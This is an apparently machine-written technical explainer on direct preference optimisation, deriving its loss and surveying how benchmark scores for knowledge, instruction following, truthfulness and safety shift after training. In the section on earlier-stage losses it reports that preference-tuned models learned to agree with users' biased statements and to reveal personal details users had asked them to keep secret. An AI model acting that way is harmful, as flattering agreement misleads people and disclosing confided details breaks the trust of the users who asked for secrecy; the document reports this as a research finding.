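# Direct preference optimisation and overfitting to preference labels: why some scores fall as others rise

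## How direct preference optimisation works

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example consists of a prompt and two answers, one of which a person or another model has judged to be better. A single loss function, of the kind used for yes-or-no classification, shifts the model towards the preferred answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which needs a second network to score answers and a reinforcement learning stage.

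Models now write and judge many of the answer pairs in preference data. Training on such pairs usually raises scores on tests that measure qualities close to those the judges preferred, but it can lower others, such as scores for factual knowledge, truthfulness or refusing unsafe requests. This is partly because the loss depends only on how much the relative probability of the two answers in each pair has changed since training began.

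### Preference pairs, rewards and RLHF

Developers first pretrain a chat model on a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually follows, in which the model learns to answer by imitating example answers. DPO generally starts from the SFT model.

DPO trains on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two answers, the chosen one $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$ (for "winning" and "losing"). The preference label records which answer was chosen, and the judge is the person or system that gives the label. A pair is synthetic when models produced the answers, the label or both. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO, used synthetic pairs in one of their experiments. They had a small model continue the openings of 25,000 film reviews, four times each, and used a sentiment classifier to pick the more positive continuation in every pair. The same classifier then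 scored the trained model, so the label and the goal were identical by construction, which is rarely true outside a controlled test.

To learn from labels one needs an assumption about where they come from. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Every answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

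$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-reward response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, and the derivation of DPO depends on this.

RLHF uses this assumption in two steps. Developers first train a reward model by taking a copy of the SFT model, adding a layer that outputs a single number, and adjusting the model to maximise the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the observed labels. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise its scores. Researchers call the language model a policy, meaning a probability distribution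 $\pi(y \mid x)$ over possible answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that the model produces one after another.

A reward model is accurate only for answers like those it has seen. If the policy wanders far from them, it can collect high scores for bad text. The RLHF objective therefore includes a penalty for distance from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model:

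$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over answers the policy produces. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers the reference model rarely produces. Beta ($\beta$) sets how heavily the objective penalises that distance.

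RLHF's problems are mostly practical. The policy has to generate fresh text throughout training. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also needs a critic, an extra network that estimates how well an answer is likely to score. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists the critic's memory and computing requirements among the reasons researchers looked for alternatives.

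### Deriving the loss

DPO begins with the same objective and solves it on paper. Writing the KL divergence as an average, dividing by $\beta$ and changing the sign turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right]$$

Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $\exp(r/\beta)$, the reward can move inside the fraction. The policy then stands over $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, which is the reference model's probability for the answer multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. These products do not add up to 1 across all answers, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each product by the sum of them all, $Z(x)$, makes them so. What remains to minimise is the KL divergence between the policy and this new distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$, and no choice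 of policy affects $Z(x)$. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions are the same. The best policy $\pi^*$ is therefore the new distribution itself, and it changes the probability of each answer, relative to the reference model, by this factor:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

When beta is 0.1 and one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's is about 2.7 times what it is under the reference model.

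Researchers knew this solution before 2023 but could do little with it directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, and nobody can compute that. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\Big[\log Z(x) + \log\pi^*(y \mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\Big].$$

The reward is now a statement about the policy. The intractable sum is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone, and the two answers in a preference pair share their prompt. In the Bradley–Terry formula only the difference between rewards counts, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. Putting a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, and asking that it give the observed labels the highest possible probability, yields the DPO loss:

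$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ is the implicit reward of an answer. It is positive if the answer is more probable under the trained model than under the reference model, and negative if it is less probable. The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected answer.

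Rafailov and colleagues proved that the change of variables loses no generality, provided that $\beta$ is positive and the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt predict the same labels and lead to the same best policy, so preference data cannot be used to tell them apart. Each set of reward functions that differ only in this way contains exactly one of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. DPO therefore fits a Bradley–Terry reward model, with the language model itself serving as the reward model.

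Lambert's *Lecture 6*, part of a course on RLHF, implements the core of the loss in four lines of code. The reference model never changes, so developers can compute its probabilities once and store them. Lambert estimates that this halves peak memory.

### What a training step does

Training follows the gradient of the loss, the direction in which small changes to the model's parameters $\theta$ alter it fastest:

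$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

A training step moves against the gradient, so the last bracket raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front of the bracket is a weight between 0 and 1, which is large when the implicit reward ranks the rejected answer above the chosen one. Before training, both implicit rewards are zero, so every pair has a weight of one half, regardless of the probabilities the reference model gives the two answers. The weight rises to 0.88 if the rejected answer's implicit reward is later 2 higher than the chosen answer's, and falls to 0.12, about a seventh as much, if it is 2 lower. The main text of the 2023 paper is the better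 source for checking the algebra, because its appendix swaps the two answers.

Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate when they raised the probability of chosen answers and lowered that of rejected ones without this weighting.

### One pair in numbers

In this example, a prompt has two very short answers, which keeps the probabilities readable, and beta is 0.1. The reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.02 and the rejected answer 0.04. After some training, the probability of the chosen answer has doubled to 0.04 and that of the rejected answer has halved to 0.02.

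The implicit reward is $0.1 \times \log 2 = 0.069$ for the chosen answer and $0.1 \times \log\tfrac{1}{2} = -0.069$ for the rejected one, a margin of 0.139. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that margin corresponds to a 53.5% chance that the chosen answer is preferred, so the loss is $-\log 0.535 = 0.626$. The loss started at $\log 2 = 0.693$, which corresponds to a 50% chance.

Suppose instead that training made both answers less likely. The chosen answer's probability halved to 0.01, and the rejected answer's fell to an eighth of its starting value, 0.005.

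| | Reference model | Chosen up, rejected down | Both down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of chosen answer | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Probability of rejected answer | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Probability of all other answers | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.985 |
| Implicit reward, chosen | 0 | 0.069 | −0.069 |
| Implicit reward, rejected | 0 | −0.069 | −0.208 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.626 | 0.626 |

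In both trained models, the chosen answer is twice as probable as the rejected one, so the margin and the loss are identical. But training has made the chosen answer common in one model and rare in the other. In the second model, the lost probability has gone to answers outside the pair, which the label gives no information about. This can happen in real training runs, and researchers call it likelihood displacement.

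A smaller beta lets the policy move further from the reference model. To bring the loss on this pair down to 0.1 with beta at 0.1, the ratio of chosen to rejected probability must grow about six-billion-fold. With beta at 0.5, it need only grow 90-fold. If each answer is 200 tokens long, the six-billion-fold change requires the probability of every token to shift by only about 6%, up in the chosen answer and down in the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues used a beta of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

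Beta values from different projects are hard to compare, because many developers now divide the log-ratio by the answer's length. For a 200-token answer, a beta of 25 on the per-token average has the same effect as a beta of 0.125 on the log-ratio of the whole answer.

### When DPO and RLHF reach the same policy

The derivation shows that RLHF and DPO have the same objective. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets out conditions under which both methods attain the best possible value of that objective, although they may take different paths to it. The paper assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model for some true reward, that the reward model used in RLHF can express that reward exactly, and that the policy can express the best policy exactly. It also assumes unlimited labels on answers drawn from the reference model, and that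 both methods find the true minimum of their losses and use the same reference model and beta. No real training run fully meets these conditions.

Differences in labellers' tastes do not by themselves make DPO and RLHF produce different policies. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves in an appendix that the two policies are the same when each answer has its own freely adjustable reward and DPO's beta equals the weight on RLHF's KL penalty. This shared policy does not, however, maximise the labellers' average satisfaction.

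Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods optimise the same objective if and only if a further condition holds. The best RLHF policy must give the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one, which fails when the reference model favours the rejected answer too strongly. The "only if" looks too strong. Suppose judges prefer the chosen answer 60% of the time, beta is 0.1, and the reference model makes the rejected answer 100 times as likely as the chosen one. The reward difference is $\log 1.5$, so the best RLHF policy raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected answer's by a factor of $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. The rejected answer is still about 1.7 times as likely as the chosen one. With unlimited labels, DPO's loss has its minimum at the same ratio, because the substitution in the derivation holds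 whichever answer is more likely. Yang and colleagues note that RLHF also leaves the rejected answer more likely in such cases.

Their underlying observation still holds. DPO rewards improvement over the reference model, so a pair can show a clearly positive margin in the training log while the policy remains more likely to write the rejected answer than the chosen one.

### From the first experiments to current pipelines

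The 2023 results were good enough to explain the enthusiasm for DPO. In the film review test, across 22 training runs, DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO had access to the true reward. In summarising forum posts, a DPO model beat human-written summaries about 61% of the time with GPT-4 as the judge, against 57% for PPO. Human raters who compared the two directly preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. However, the models had at most 6 billion parameters, and with a simple prompt, GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

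Rafailov and colleagues also noticed that the win rate on dialogue declined slightly as training went on. In their closing discussion, they asked whether this was an example of over-optimisation, in which further training improves the objective while real quality falls, and how over-optimisation would appear in a method without a separate reward model. They left both questions open.

DPO is now one of several methods in use. Lambert thinks it produces a solid model but not the best one, and that most large laboratories have the engineering staff to run methods that can produce better models. For training on reasoning and agent tasks, where a program can check the result, developers often skip preference tuning altogether, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) relied mainly on RLHF with a reward model for its chat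 behaviour.

Among open models DPO remains common, though its place in the sequence varies:

- **After SFT.** Olmo 3, a fully open model from late 2025, went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. As *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes its data, just under half of some 260,000 pairs set a strong model's answer against a weak one's, and GPT-4.1 judged almost all of the rest. In *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) DPO is half of a combined loss, whose other half scores each answer separately as right or wrong.
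- **Instead of SFT.** The developers of *Thomson* (2026) ran two rounds of DPO before reinforcement learning because a separate SFT stage had quickly eroded the model's general abilities, while DPO did less damage.
- **After distillation.** *Limite 1B* (2026), a small model that first learned from a larger teacher, had a single pass of 140 updates with 128 pairs in each.
- **After reinforcement learning.** The developers of *Apertus 1.5* (2026) applied DPO late, and in two forms. Offline DPO uses a fixed set of pairs. Online DPO draws new answers from the current policy for every batch and has a judge pick the best and the worst. The 8-billion-parameter model received only the online form. On the 70-billion one that alone led to short, brittle answers, so offline training came first. The average benchmark score rose from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the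 larger.

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) applied DPO to a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, using preference pairs made for Olmo 3. The loss converged normally, but benchmark accuracy fell below that of the starting SFT model. A conventional model trained with the same recipe showed no such drop. The team suspected the mechanisms that spread work evenly across the sub-networks, which they had tuned for much higher learning rates, and switched them off. After this and other changes to the run, DPO improved the answers without harming reasoning.

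## What to measure: scores that rise and fall after training

The loss and the margin describe only how a model ranks its training pairs. Developers give the model the same tests before and after DPO to find out whether its answers have improved. Often, some scores rise while others fall.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) gives an early description of this trade-off. The model tended to overfit when trained with DPO for long enough, and a gain on one test, such as MT-Bench, usually came with a loss on others, such as MMLU. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn conversations, and a strong model grades the answers out of 10. MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from school level to professional exams.

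The team responded in two ways. They added a small SFT term to the DPO loss, which rewards the model for keeping the chosen answers probable. They also used a reward model to select pairs with good chosen answers wherever no known solution could settle the matter, which left 160,000 examples. The scores they published for each stage come from a run with both changes:

| Test | Items | Code SFT | General SFT | DPO | Final model | Standard error |
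|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (grade out of 10) | 160 | 6.79 | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.22 | 0.16 |
| MMLU (%) | 14,042 | 72.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.7 | 0.35 |
| GSM8K, school maths (%) | 1,319 | 77.6 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 92.3 | 0.9 |
| HumanEval, programming (%) | 164 | 70.7 | 66.5 | 67.1 | 73.2 | 3.7 |
| IFEval, exact instructions (%) | 541 | 46.4 | 61.4 | 61.7 | 79.9 | 2.1 |

NVIDIA produced the final model with three further rounds of training, using its own loss function. The standard errors were calculated for this report from the number of items, as explained below.

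At the DPO stage, MT-Bench fell by 0.09 and MMLU rose by 0.1, the reverse of the example in NVIDIA's text. These figures can't be used to test for the trade-off, because the run already included the measures meant to prevent it. A plain DPO run on the same model would be needed to show how large the problem was and how much those measures helped.

### Separating a change from noise

A test score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. If a model can answer a share $p$ of all questions of a certain kind, its score on $N$ of them has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. A score of 78% on 14,000 questions has a standard error of 0.35 percentage points. For graded answers, the standard error is the standard deviation of the grades divided by $\sqrt{N}$. The MT-Bench figure of 0.16 assumes a standard deviation of 2 across 160 grades. This figure is probably a little low, because each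 conversation supplies two grades, which tend to rise and fall together.

A change of less than about two standard errors is weak evidence that a model has improved or worsened. In NVIDIA's table, every change at the DPO stage is smaller than one standard error. The 0.6-point gain on HumanEval is one more problem solved out of 164. The later rise in IFEval, from 61.7% to 79.9%, is far too large to be noise.

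Comparing two scores adds the noise of both. If the two models had answered different sets of MMLU questions, the standard error of the difference would be $0.35 \times \sqrt{2}$, or 0.49 points. But developers normally use the same questions for both, and this allows a paired comparison. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the difference. Only the flips count. If a share $b$ of the questions goes from right to wrong and a share $c$ from wrong to right, the score changes by $c - b$, with a standard error of

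$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (c-b)^2}{N}}.$$

Suppose 2% of MMLU answers change from right to wrong and 3% change from wrong to right. The one-point gain then has a standard error of 0.19 points, so it is very unlikely to be chance. With only the two total scores, the standard error would be 0.49 points, and the gain would be barely distinguishable from noise. A paired comparison helps more when the two models agree on more questions, and a model just trained with DPO usually agrees with the SFT model it started from on most of them.

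Models also give different answers to the same question when they sample their words at random. *Olmo 3* (2025) measured the effect on scores by running its tests three times on each of 14 models. The typical standard deviation between runs was 0.22 points for MMLU and 0.25 for MATH, a set of competition problems. It was 0.88 for IFEval and 1.24 for AlpacaEval, in which one model compares another's answers with those of a reference model. These figures cover only the randomness in generating answers. Changing the questions or retraining the model would add more variation.

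The effect of retraining can be very large. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model eight times on the same preference pairs, changing only the random seed. The training set was small, at 549 pairs about company filings. In about 70% of them, a long analytical answer beat a shorter version without its figures and dates. The others contrasted a call to the right software tool with a call to the wrong one. Like NVIDIA, Yuan added an SFT term to the loss. Each of three tests had 160 questions:

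| Task | Before DPO | After DPO (mean of 8 runs) | Change | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting a company, section and date | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 | −1.80 to +0.86 |
| Writing a tool call in JSON, a data format | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 | −5.31 to −1.95 |
| Choosing one of five labels for a request | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 | −34.92 to −25.47 |

On the labelling task, the eight trained models scored between 48.8% and 76.9%. A developer who had done only one run could have reported a drop of anywhere from 17 to 45 points.

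A small test often misses a real loss, so finding "no significant difference" does not prove that nothing changed. Yuan therefore set a tolerance of 5 points in advance and counted an ability as preserved only if the 90% interval for the change lay entirely within it, both across questions and across training runs. Extraction met this standard. The JSON task lost less than 5 points on average but failed because its interval across questions extended to −5.31. That interval also excludes zero, so the loss is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

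### When an average hides opposite movements

A score can stay the same while the model forgets some facts and learns others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that such changes should not cancel out, because knowing one president does not make up for forgetting another. They counted answers that went from right to wrong separately from those that went from wrong to right, for nearly 30 combinations of model and training method, but did not isolate the effect of DPO. Instruction tuning, the broad stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, brought gains in maths and low to moderate forgetting, which was worst for questions about culture and general knowledge.

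Some flips are only luck. With $k$ options per question and accuracies $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share that goes from right to wrong through guessing as

$$\frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}).$$

The first factor is the share of questions that the model got right by a lucky guess before training, and the second is the share it got wrong afterwards. For NVIDIA's MMLU scores before and after DPO, the formula gives 1.6%, or about 220 questions that would flip from right to wrong by luck alone. About as many would flip from wrong to right, yet the total number of correct answers changed by only about 14. The formula assumes that the two models guess independently. A DPO model probably repeats many of the guesses made by the model it was trained from, so the true number of lucky flips should be lower.

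Over all eight of Yuan's runs, extraction had 15 flips to right and 22 to wrong, which looks like ordinary fluctuation. The JSON task had 45 flips to wrong and none to right. The model had missed only two questions there before training, so it had little room to improve, but five questions accounted for 28 of the 45 losses. In 35 of the 45 cases, the model called the correct tool but entered the wrong company code, a specific fault that a developer could look for in the training data.

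An average over several tests can also hide opposite differences in individual scores. While developing Olmo 3, the team trained the same 7-billion-parameter SFT model on different sets of preference pairs. The model averaged 55.5% over nine tests after training on an older set from the previous Olmo generation, and 55.4% after training on a newer set with GPT-4.1 as the judge. But the newer set led to a higher score on AlpacaEval, which uses a judge to compare responses (47.5% against 35.2%), and a lower score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows exact instructions (80.8% against 84.5%).

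The same can happen within a single test. In the second half of Yuan's training runs, accuracy on the labelling task recovered from 58.7% to 63.6% as the model got better at the format, with invented labels falling from 19.6% of answers to 10.6%. Over the same steps, the model got worse at choosing among the valid labels, and valid but wrong labels rose from 21.7% of answers to 25.8%.

### Abilities that declined

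A lower score can mean that the model has lost an ability, or only that it now answers in a format that loses marks. On Yuan's labelling task, most of the drop came from lost ability. Before DPO, the model made errors of any kind on 6.25% of requests. Afterwards, it chose a valid but wrong label for 25.8%, so at least 19 of the 30 lost points came from wrong choices rather than formatting. The added SFT term did not prevent this loss, and whether it reduced it is unknown because Yuan did not train a version without the term.

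The preference pairs contained no labelling or extraction examples, yet the model could still do extraction after training, so missing examples alone don't explain the loss in labelling. Yuan suggests that labelling suffered most because its answers, a few tokens long, were least like the long prose that the pairs rewarded, but three tasks are too few to establish that. Extraction may also have had an advantage, since at least half its questions concerned a company and a section of its filings that appeared in the training pairs.

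Olmo 3 offers a broader test on much larger models. Its Think models write out long reasoning before answering, and its Instruct models answer directly. The table shows scores before and after DPO, in per cent, with the change in brackets.

| Test | Think 7B | Think 32B | Instruct 7B | Instruct 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 → 50.6 (+6.7) | 69.1 → 78.6 (+9.5) | 21.8 → 43.3 (+21.5) | 42.2 → 69.7 (+27.5) |
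| MATH | 94.4 → 92.4 (−2.0) | 95.6 → 95.9 (+0.3) | 65.1 → 79.6 (+14.5) | 74.4 → 86.6 (+12.2) |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 67.8 → 75.1 (+7.3) | 75.8 → 81.9 (+6.1) | 20.0 → 18.8 (−1.2) | 35.4 → 49.6 (+14.2) |
| MMLU | 74.9 → 74.8 (−0.1) | 85.3 → 85.2 (−0.1) | 67.1 → 69.1 (+2.0) | 79.0 → 81.9 (+2.9) |
| PopQA, factual recall | 20.8 → 24.7 (+3.9) | 33.1 → 37.0 (+3.9) | 16.5 → 20.7 (+4.2) | 23.7 → 28.5 (+4.8) |
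| IFEval | 77.9 → 75.9 (−2.0) | 83.9 → 80.6 (−3.3) | 81.7 → 82.0 (+0.3) | 87.7 → 87.3 (−0.4) |
| Safety | 65.8 → 67.7 (+1.9) | 64.8 → 65.3 (+0.5) | 89.5 → 89.9 (+0.4) | 92.1 → 88.9 (−3.2) |

MMLU scores held steady or rose, and PopQA scores rose in all four models, so these results don't show the loss of knowledge that NVIDIA described. The gains were also much larger than the losses, especially for the Instruct models.

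The Think models declined most consistently at following exact instructions. IFEval scores fell at both sizes. Scores on IFBench, a harder test of the same skill, fell by 1.7 points for the smaller model and 2.6 for the larger. *Olmo 3* gives the larger model's IFEval loss as 3.3 points in one table and 1.4 in another, so the size of that loss is uncertain. Experiments on the 7-billion-parameter development model suggest that the preference pairs caused the decline. The Think models trained only on pairs matching a strong model's answer with a weak one's. Training the development model only on such pairs lowered its IFEval score from 83.2% to 78.6%, but with GPT-judged pairs added, it scored 83.0%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the Think models for following checkable instructions later raised their IFEval scores to 88% and 89%.

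The safety score of the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model fell by 3.2 points, from 92.1% to 88.9%, although about a tenth of its DPO prompts came from safety datasets. Its shortfall from a perfect score grew by about 40%, which is a more useful measure than the drop in points because failures matter most for safety. The smaller Instruct model, trained with a similar recipe, gained 0.4 points, so the data does not inevitably lower the score.

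### Losses that began at another stage

A team that tests only its finished model can blame DPO for damage done earlier in training. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained with anchored preference optimisation (APO), a variant of DPO. Scores improved in maths, science, coding, chat, instruction following and languages other than English. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), a reader's summary of Hugging Face's training guide, puts the gain on instruction-following tests such as IFEval at 15 to 20 points. But the model did worse on RULER, which tests how well a model uses information spread through very long texts.

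Hugging Face traced the loss to an earlier stage, when the model trained on 140 billion tokens of reasoning examples. The preference data may have contributed, since it contained nothing longer than 24,000 tokens and the model handles texts of up to 128,000. The announcement doesn't give RULER scores from before and after APO, so the share of the loss due to preference training is unknown.

The team repaired the damage by merging models, which means averaging their parameters. They first averaged several APO checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model. They then merged that average, weighted 0.9, with an earlier checkpoint that was still good at long texts, weighted 0.1. The merged model matched the base model's RULER score on texts of up to 128,000 tokens and, according to Hugging Face, kept its performance on a wide range of other tasks.

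Merging does not always work so well. Harmon and colleagues merged specialised models with the models they came from, and in two of three cases even a small share of the older model lowered performance. The third improved slightly overall but still lost some earlier knowledge. They suggest that their models had become too different from each other, or that merging works better with more than two checkpoints. A merged model therefore needs the same tests as a newly trained one.

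An older study separated the stages more carefully. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, took four models with between 1.4 and 7 billion parameters and tested them before SFT, after SFT, and after either PPO or DPO. The data came from Anthropic's collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Averaged over the four models and both methods, the relative changes from start to finish were:

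- **Ethics:** a 31% improvement in recognising immoral acts. The share of such acts that the models failed to flag fell from 56.8% to 40.3% with DPO.
- **Stereotypes:** a 150% increase in agreement with biased statements.
- **Truthfulness:** a 25% fall in accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions.
- **Privacy:** a 12% increase in how often the models revealed personal details that a user had asked them to keep secret.

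Toxicity hardly changed. SFT caused most of the change in stereotypes and truthfulness, and only the privacy loss came mainly from PPO and DPO. Li and colleagues think that preference data about helpfulness made the models more likely to comply with a user's latest request, even when the user had earlier asked for secrecy.

They offer a similar explanation for the stereotype scores. The test prompted the models to say whether they agreed with a biased statement, so a model that had learned to agree with users would score badly whether or not it was otherwise biased against the groups concerned. Both the habit of agreeing and the bias are faults, but a developer would need different data to correct each.

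### Style that a test penalises

Yuan nearly reported a collapse in accuracy that had not happened. Midway through training, average accuracy on the extraction task was 61.6% under exact-match scoring. The model had begun to write "1" where the answer key had "Item 1", or the reverse. Counting the two forms as the same raised the score to 98.8%. By the end of training, the share of answers with such differences had fallen from 37% to 9%, so a developer who stopped at the midpoint would have seen the effect at its worst, before it largely disappeared.

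Harmon and colleagues found the same problem in models trained heavily on code. Some put their answers inside Python programs, and some gave a number where the test required the letter of an option. Much of what looked like lost knowledge was a failure to extract the answer. Counting unreadable answers separately from wrong ones, as Yuan did, prevents this confusion. Unreadable answers still matter, because if another program has to read the output and requires "Item 1", then "1" is an error.

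The most common change of style after DPO is in the length of answers. In the unfiltered Olmo 3 preference data, chosen answers were often much longer than rejected ones, and the gap was more than about 540 tokens for a fifth of the pairs. Models trained on such data learned to write long answers. The Olmo 3 team limited the gap to 100 tokens in chat pairs and multi-turn conversations, and the resulting models wrote much shorter answers.

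The shorter answers lowered the models' scores on maths tests, where writing out more steps helps. But when the developers tried the models by hand, they almost always preferred the concise version, and they chose it despite the lower scores. After reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model that started from the concise version performed better than one that started from the wordier, higher-scoring version. The developers think this was because answers were limited to 8,000 tokens during that training, and the concise model made better use of the space.

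### Style that a judge rewards

Judges can make the opposite error and give a model credit for its style. Models that act as judges tend to prefer longer answers, so AlpacaEval 2 adjusts its results for length. This adjustment can lower the score of a model trained on labels from a judge that favoured longer answers. In an experiment in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer than one whose training pairs favoured the answer from the larger of two models. The first model scored unexpectedly low on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a different judge, probably because of the length adjustment.

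The adjustment corrects for length but not for other matters of taste, such as layout and tone. This matters most for the largest gains in the Olmo 3 table, the Instruct models' 21.5 and 27.5 points on AlpacaEval 2. GPT-4.1 labelled part of these models' training data, and AlpacaEval normally uses a GPT model as its judge, so the gains could reflect a shared taste. Experiments on the development model suggest that this is not the main explanation. Strong-against-weak pairs, which involved no judge, raised its AlpacaEval score from 23.8% to 46.1%, while the best set of GPT-judged pairs raised it to 47.0%. The Instruct models also gained on MATH and PopQA, where answers are either right or wrong, which points to real improvement.

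An AlpacaEval score is a poor guide to other abilities. After further training with reinforcement learning, the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model's AlpacaEval score fell from 69.7% to 59.8%, while its MATH score rose from 86.6% to 93.4%. The best amount of preference data also varied between tests. Scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles peaked at about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, but scores on a hard mathematics competition were still rising when the other two began to fall. How long a developer trains a model therefore depends partly on which test they choose.

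Trying the model by hand can reveal faults that no benchmark covers. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* records that the SmolLM3 team found a serious bug this way. Users' custom instructions were missing from the training samples, and the standard scores had not revealed this.

### Changes that accuracy does not capture

Most of these tests score one answer at a time, so they cannot show whether a model's answers have become less varied. One partial check is pass@K, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in K attempts. If DPO only made the model repeat its most reliable solutions, its lead over the SFT model would shrink or vanish as K grew, because the SFT model would have more chances to find other solutions. The Olmo 3 developers tested both models on two years of a mathematics competition, and the DPO model stayed ahead at every K they tried, up to 32. This is good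 evidence that DPO had not narrowed the range of problems the model could solve, but it is weak evidence about open-ended writing, where variety is valuable in itself and no program can check the result.

Accuracy scores can also hide a loss of confidence. In Yuan's tests, the model always wrote its most probable next token, so the score changed only when a wrong token overtook the right one. On the JSON task, accuracy fell by 3.5 points, but the average probability per token of the correct answers fell by about 65% when Yuan ran the model at higher numerical precision than in training. At the training precision, and measured from a slightly later checkpoint, it fell by about 20%. A user who samples answers at random would be more likely to get errors than the test score suggests. Developers who use a model's probabilities to decide when to trust it also need to test calibration, by checking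 that answers given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

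## Deciding what the preference label stands for

A judge comparing two answers may care about accuracy, completeness, tone and safety, but the label records only which answer the judge preferred. DPO learns a single ranking of the possible answers to each prompt from many such labels. If the top-ranked answer is not the most accurate one, a model that learns the ranking perfectly can become less accurate. Some of the drops in score that developers measure after DPO may therefore come from the labels, and a better optimiser would produce those drops more reliably instead of preventing them.

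### How the reward moves other scores

With $\lambda = 1/\beta$, so that a larger $\lambda$ means stronger optimisation, the best policy from the derivation of DPO is

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\lambda r(x,y)}}{Z_\lambda(x)}.$$

Taking the logarithm and differentiating with respect to $\lambda$ gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\log\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r],$$

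because the derivative of $\log Z_\lambda$ is the average reward. An answer gains probability while its reward is above the policy's current average, and loses probability once the average has overtaken it.

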